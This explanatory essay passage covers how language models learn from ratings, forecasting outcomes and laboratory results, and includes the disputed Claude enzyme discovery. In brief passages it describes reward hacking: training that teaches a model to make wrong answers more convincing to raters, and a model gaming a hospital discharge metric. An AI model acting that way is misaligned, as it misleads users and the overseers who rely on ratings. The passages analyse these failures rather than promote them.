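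Running a program is a real experiment, but it tests only the program. A proof checker checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions. When Patel pointed to models' success in mathematics, Sutton distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where he said the consequences of actions have to be learned. A practice environment behaves only as its builders programmed it to. If a model tested the useless drug on simulated patients, the results would reflect whatever the programmer believed about the drug. Searching the web instead would usually only give the model more text.

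Tools therefore let language models run experiments on software. For most other questions, tools provide only a substitute for experiments, unless they are measuring instruments. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that read environmental sensors, point telescopes and control robot arms in a laboratory, and some research groups have begun to connect models to laboratories in this way.

### Ratings as experiments on raters

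Human feedback training also tests a model's output. The model writes two answers, and a rater chooses the one she prefers. The model doesn't control her choice, and the reward model may predict it wrongly. This training therefore includes an intervention, which pretraining lacks, but the intervention acts on the rater rather than on what the answers describe.

| Source of the training signal | What the model's output changes | The result |
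|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nothing | The next piece of text that someone wrote |
| Preference rating | What the rater reads | Which answer she prefers |
| Unit test | What the computer runs | Whether the program passes |
| Report on a treatment | What the patient takes | Whether he recovers |

Suppose raters who compare two answers about boiling water choose the one that agrees with the user's mistake 62 per cent of the time. From 100 such comparisons, a developer could estimate this figure to within about 5 percentage points, and from 10,000 to within about half a point. The extra 9,900 comparisons make the estimate more precise but add no information about water, because all a reward model can reliably learn from ratings is how raters choose between answers.

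Raters usually prefer true answers to false ones, but that preference can mislead in the same way as the drug's apparent success, so it doesn't show that such a theory is good enough. Suppose half of 1,000 answers include an explanation, and 80 per cent of those are correct, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The raters never check facts, and they approve 90 per cent of the answers with an explanation and 30 per cent of those without.

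As in the medical example, the raters approve 78 per cent of the correct answers and 42 per cent of the wrong ones. Training the model on their approval would teach it to add an explanation to every answer, right or wrong. Approval would then rise to 90 per cent for both, and the ratings would no longer distinguish them, even though a developer might conclude from the first figures that the raters can recognise the truth. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which training made wrong answers more convincing and evaluators accepted more of them.

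A developer can look for the problem by experimenting on the raters, for example by adding explanations to randomly chosen wrong answers and checking whether approval rises. Hosking and colleagues did something similar when they had models write in a cautious or an assertive style and compared the ratings with the true error rates. Ordinary rating data seldom isolates one feature like this. The answers differ in length, tone and accuracy all at once, so the reward model may attribute the effect of one feature to another.

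### When the rater has checked

For some questions, the rater's reaction determines whether the answer was good. If someone wants a cake she will enjoy, her opinion after eating it settles whether the recipe worked. Silver and Sutton use this example to distinguish two kinds of human feedback. When an expert reads a recipe and approves it before anyone has baked it, they call that "prejudgement". When a person eats the cake and says whether she liked it, she is reporting a consequence of the recipe. They count her report as a "grounded" reward, meaning one that comes from the environment in which the model acts, even though a person gives it.

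Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what a model can discover, because it can't learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. If doctors believed in the useless drug, they would mark down advice to go without it, however often the model gave that advice. Silver and Sutton expect rewards based on consequences to lead to better assistance, but their argument is about the future of the field. They don't report an experiment that compares models trained on such rewards with models trained on raters' prejudgements.

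When the question is about something outside the rater, such as the boiling point of water, her choice is good evidence if she has checked. Not every rater would have to. Suppose that a share c of the raters look up the boiling point and always choose the correction, while the others still choose it only 38 per cent of the time. The correction then wins

c + (1 − c) × 0.38

of the comparisons. This is more than half once c passes about 19 per cent, so if one rater in five checked, training would begin to favour the truth. If half of them checked, the correction would win 69 per cent of the time. However, raters will probably check the easy questions more often than the hard ones, so training would improve the answers least where users most need help.

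Some of the signals Silver and Sutton call grounded are no closer to the truth than a rating is. Their list includes exam results and energy consumption, but also "likes", which measure approval. They also propose using users' satisfaction to adjust how a system chooses and combines its signals, so that people can correct a badly chosen goal. But this brings back the problem of raters who are satisfied with something false.

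Even an honest report of what happened can mislead. Suppose a health assistant recommends the useless drug to everyone, and patients later report whether they took it and whether they recovered. If patients with mild illness are more likely to follow the advice, the reports will again show recovery rates of 78 and 42 per cent, even though every patient has checked their own result. To learn that the drug does nothing, the assistant would have to choose at random which patients to recommend it to, and the patients would have to agree to take part and follow its advice.

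## What changes when predictions are tested against real results?

Suppose a researcher runs the drug trial properly and finds that 60 per cent of patients recover with or without the drug. A language model can receive that result in three ways. A developer can use it to score the model's answers and adjust the model's parameters. The model can read the trial report while it works on a question. Or developers can include the published report in the pretraining text of later models.

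| How the result arrives | What the model receives | How long the effect lasts | What else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward | A score for each answer | Until further training changes it | Similar questions, through shared parameters |
| As text read during a task | The figures themselves | Until the task ends, unless someone saves them | Only that task |
| As a publication in later training text | The figures, among everything else written about the drug | As long as the later model is in use | Any task where the model draws on the finding |

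Reading the report is the fastest of these and conveys the most per result. "Sixty per cent of both groups recovered" contains two rates and a comparison, whereas a reward only scores the model's answer. But the model has to find the report again to help the next patient who asks about the drug in a new conversation. A reward can change how the model handles questions that nobody has scored. A published report can reach every later model, but it competes with whatever believers in the drug have written.

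### Training on events with known outcomes

Forecasts can be rewarded without relying on a rater's opinion, because an event either happens or doesn't. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on such outcomes. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and gave each question a random date on which betting was still open. The model read news headlines from before that date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a program had generated.

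All these events were already over, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes, but they had to keep them from the model. Every test question had a forecast date later than the last outcome in the training data. The researchers also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for news stories that gave away later information, and dropped the questions that came with such stories. Questions such as "Will this happen before December?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so a set of questions that have already closed contains too many yeses. To avoid this, the researchers kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

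The table shows results on 1,265 test questions. Lower is better in both columns, and forecasting 50 per cent on every question would give a squared error of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

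Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the market. Averaging seven forecasts may have contributed, but training on the first 10,000 questions had already reduced the error to 0.199. All the test questions came after the training outcomes, so the model can't have improved by memorising what happened. It had learned something about forecasting that applied to new events of the same kind. The experiment doesn't show whether the training also improved its answers about medicine or physics.

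The researchers also simulated betting one share on every test question. The trained model would have made a $52 profit, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market, because it only has to be right about whether the price is too high or too low. Suppose an event has a 65 per cent chance of happening, and a share that pays $1 if it happens costs 61 cents. A model that forecasts 90 per cent is further from the truth than the price is, but buying the share still earns 4 cents on average.

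### How real outcomes can teach false certainty

Turtel and colleagues found that the standard version of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, made the model overconfident even though it was trained on real outcomes. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and the model forecasts 0 per cent in half of its attempts and 10 per cent in the other half.

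| Outcome | Reward for forecasting 0% | Reward for forecasting 10% | Advantage of 0% before division | Advantage of 0% after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen (9 in 10) | 0 | −0.01 | +0.005 | +1 |
| It happens (1 in 10) | −1 | −0.81 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.005 | +0.8 |

The average slightly favours the correct forecast, 10 per cent, before division. Division makes a rare, heavily penalised mistake count no more than a common, tiny gain, so training pushes the model towards 0 per cent.

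In the experiment, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, its response described this as improbable and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent of forecasts were that extreme, but that version sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not reward clear writing, so the researchers added separate penalties for these faults.

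Ranking forecasts by how close they came has the same weakness as the division. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on pairs of its own forecasts, in which 5 per cent ranks above 10 per cent if the event didn't happen. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0 would rank above the correct forecast of 10 per cent nine times out of ten. The method in *Future-as-Label* (2026) subtracts the group's average reward without dividing. It also scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which penalises false certainty more heavily than squared error does.

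Chance makes learning from outcomes slow even with a suitable score. One check can show whether an arithmetic answer is right, but comparing two probability forecasters can take hundreds of outcomes. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always says 70 per cent while another always says 60. When an event happens, the better forecaster's squared error is lower by 0.07, and when it doesn't, it is higher by 0.13. The average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 per event, and the standard deviation of the difference for a single event is about 0.09. It would take about 340 independent events for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

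### Forecasting systems in 2026

Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, while filters blocked anything published after each question's cut-off date. Its squared error on 265 questions was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the Qwen model cost about 5 per cent as much to run.

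The cost saving is more convincing than the lead in accuracy. In Turtel's test, a difference of 0.010 between two models was not statistically significant on 1,265 questions, so a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is very weak evidence that one model is more accurate. If the two papers' scores are on the same scale, a forecaster that always predicted 50 per cent would have done slightly better than either model.

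In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more training out of each event by having the model search for information and forecast on several dates before the outcome. The squared error of the model, GLM-4.5-Air, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores aren't comparable with Turtel's because the questions differ. After further experiments, they attributed the gains to using several dates and found that the model had improved both at finding information and at turning it into probabilities. But forecasts of the same event are all scored against one outcome, which depends partly on luck, so forecasting one event on ten dates provides less evidence than forecasting ten separate events.

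*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that forecasts events whose outcomes are not yet known. It stores each forecast, waits for the outcome and then updates the model's parameters. This removes the risk that the answer has leaked into the training text, but it limits training to the pace of the events. Models trained this way improved over successive days.

It is less clear how trained models now compare with human forecasters. In 2024, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* that a system that searched for news and combined several forecasts came close, on average, to the combined forecast of people on competitive forecasting sites. A year later, Turtel's trained model was still well behind Polymarket. Afifi and Ye report gains over other models or over the same model before training, so their results don't establish that trained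 models have caught up with the market.

None of these forecasters intervenes in the events it predicts. A forecaster trained on the records of patients who chose whether to take the useless drug would score well for giving the same misleading figure that a model pretrained on those records would learn.

### Measurements from a laboratory

A laboratory can let a language model test its predictions by experiment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and robots tested them. The model received the measurements and used them to design the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the companies reported that it made the protein at a cost 40 per cent below the previous best.

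GPT-5 received these results only as input, and its parameters stayed the same. The comparison was with an earlier recipe, so it doesn't show how much the language model contributed. A conventional optimisation program might also have found savings with the same number of tests. The experiments involved only one protein, and people still handled the reagents.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, trained ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on about 640,000 problems. Some of the problems drew on recorded laboratory measurements, such as whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. FutureHouse reported that ether0 outperformed general-purpose models and human experts at designing molecules. Using existing measurements made training on this scale affordable, since nobody had to run a new experiment for each answer. But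 to score a molecule that nobody has measured, a developer needs either a new experiment or a program that predicts the result, and the prediction may be wrong.

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, a dispute over a biological finding showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell where a model's result came from. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

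In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how copies of Claude searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One copy noticed a row of repeated DNA units next to the gene for such an enzyme, along with a partner gene, in a virus that infects bacteria. Anthropic named this system ART. During the search, Claude read sequences that laboratories had already recorded, and its parameters did not change. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments that followed.

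Those experiments showed that infected bacteria produce a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate units, but did not show what the system does. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) adds that Anthropic has not demonstrated that the enzyme is active. A 2021 paper had already identified the enzyme in the virus's genome, and Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known. The company claims novelty for the repeats and the partner gene.

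Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says his group identified the same sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. If he is right, the Copenhagen group found the system first, regardless of how Claude found it.

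According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre told CNN that information about his work might have entered Claude's training data, or that Anthropic's scientists might have guided the search with more prior knowledge than they disclosed. He considers the second explanation more plausible but says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and that there is no established evidence that it used his material.

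Infobae describes two Anthropic tests that bear on these explanations. In one, the company gave the relevant DNA directly to seven of its models, and the four most capable spotted the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. A model therefore doesn't need to have seen Mestre's drafts to notice the pattern when given the right sequence. The test doesn't explain how the original search arrived at that sequence among more than 200,000 enzyme genes.

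Anthropic also reran the whole search ten times with the same system and instructions, and no run found the repeats. If each run had a 26 per cent chance of success, all ten would fail only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. These failures fit a lucky search better than a memorised answer or instructions that pointed to the target, since either should have helped the later runs too. But the evidence comes from one of the parties, and outsiders would need the full records of the search and of Claude's training data to check it.

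In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. Their result makes an independent discovery by Anthropic more believable, but it is not evidence of who was first.

### What real results cost

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during its training. Checking them one at a time would take about two months if each check were a one-second program test, and more than 14,000 years if each were a day-long experiment.

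Laboratories can run many experiments at once, as Ginkgo's robots did, but this doesn't shorten each round. GPT-5 received results from 36,000 mixtures, but had only five chances to use one round's results to design the next. If a treatment takes a year to work, each round of the trial takes at least a year, however many patients join.

Biological results also vary by chance. Suppose a different drug raises the recovery rate from 60 to 65 per cent. In a trial with 50 patients in each group, the treated group would do worse than the untreated one more than a quarter of the time, and training on that result would reward a model for the wrong prediction. With 500 patients in each group, the treated group would do worse in about one trial in 20. The larger trial gives a more reliable reward but needs ten times as many patients.

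A failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong. If a procedure has ten steps and each works 95 per cent of the time, the whole procedure works only about 60 per cent of the time. Testing each step separately could locate the fault, but that takes ten more experiments. Without them, a training algorithm such as GRPO needs many attempts to distinguish good steps from bad ones, which is practical for software but rarely for living cells.

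Researchers may not give children a suspected poison to measure the harm, or start an epidemic to compare two responses, however large their budget. They can study accidental exposures and past epidemics, and a model can read their reports or receive rewards for predicting what happened. But the exposed people may have differed from everyone else in ways that nobody recorded, as the patients who chose the drug did.

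### What people still have to decide

Someone has to choose what to measure before using results to reward a model. If a hospital counts patients as recovered when they go home within a week, a model can score well by recommending that doctors discharge them early. The measurement may be accurate but wrong for the question, and to notice that, someone has to compare it with what patients want, which is to be well. Similarly, a lower cost per gram for one protein is a real result, but a company that needs a different protein can't assume it will save as much.

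People also decide which questions are worth answering. The number of times Trump says "Ukraine" at a press event is easy to count, which makes it a good betting question, but few people need to know it. The questions that matter most to a patient or a government may take decades to settle or have no agreed measure. A model trained on whatever is easy to score would get the most practice on questions with plentiful outcomes, which may not be the questions people most need help with.

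Models can do part of this work. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude only for "interesting new examples" of one type of enzyme, and Claude judged what counted as interesting. In CNN's report on the dispute, which Scripps News published, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called this a real shift from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. He added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. In this case, people chose the family of enzymes, reviewed Claude's report and ran the experiments that followed.

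A language model could also suggest better measures of recovery, or point out that a trial had ignored side effects. But suppose the second drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points and makes one patient in three nauseous for a month. A trial can measure both effects precisely, but the patients would still have to say whether the improvement was worth the nausea.
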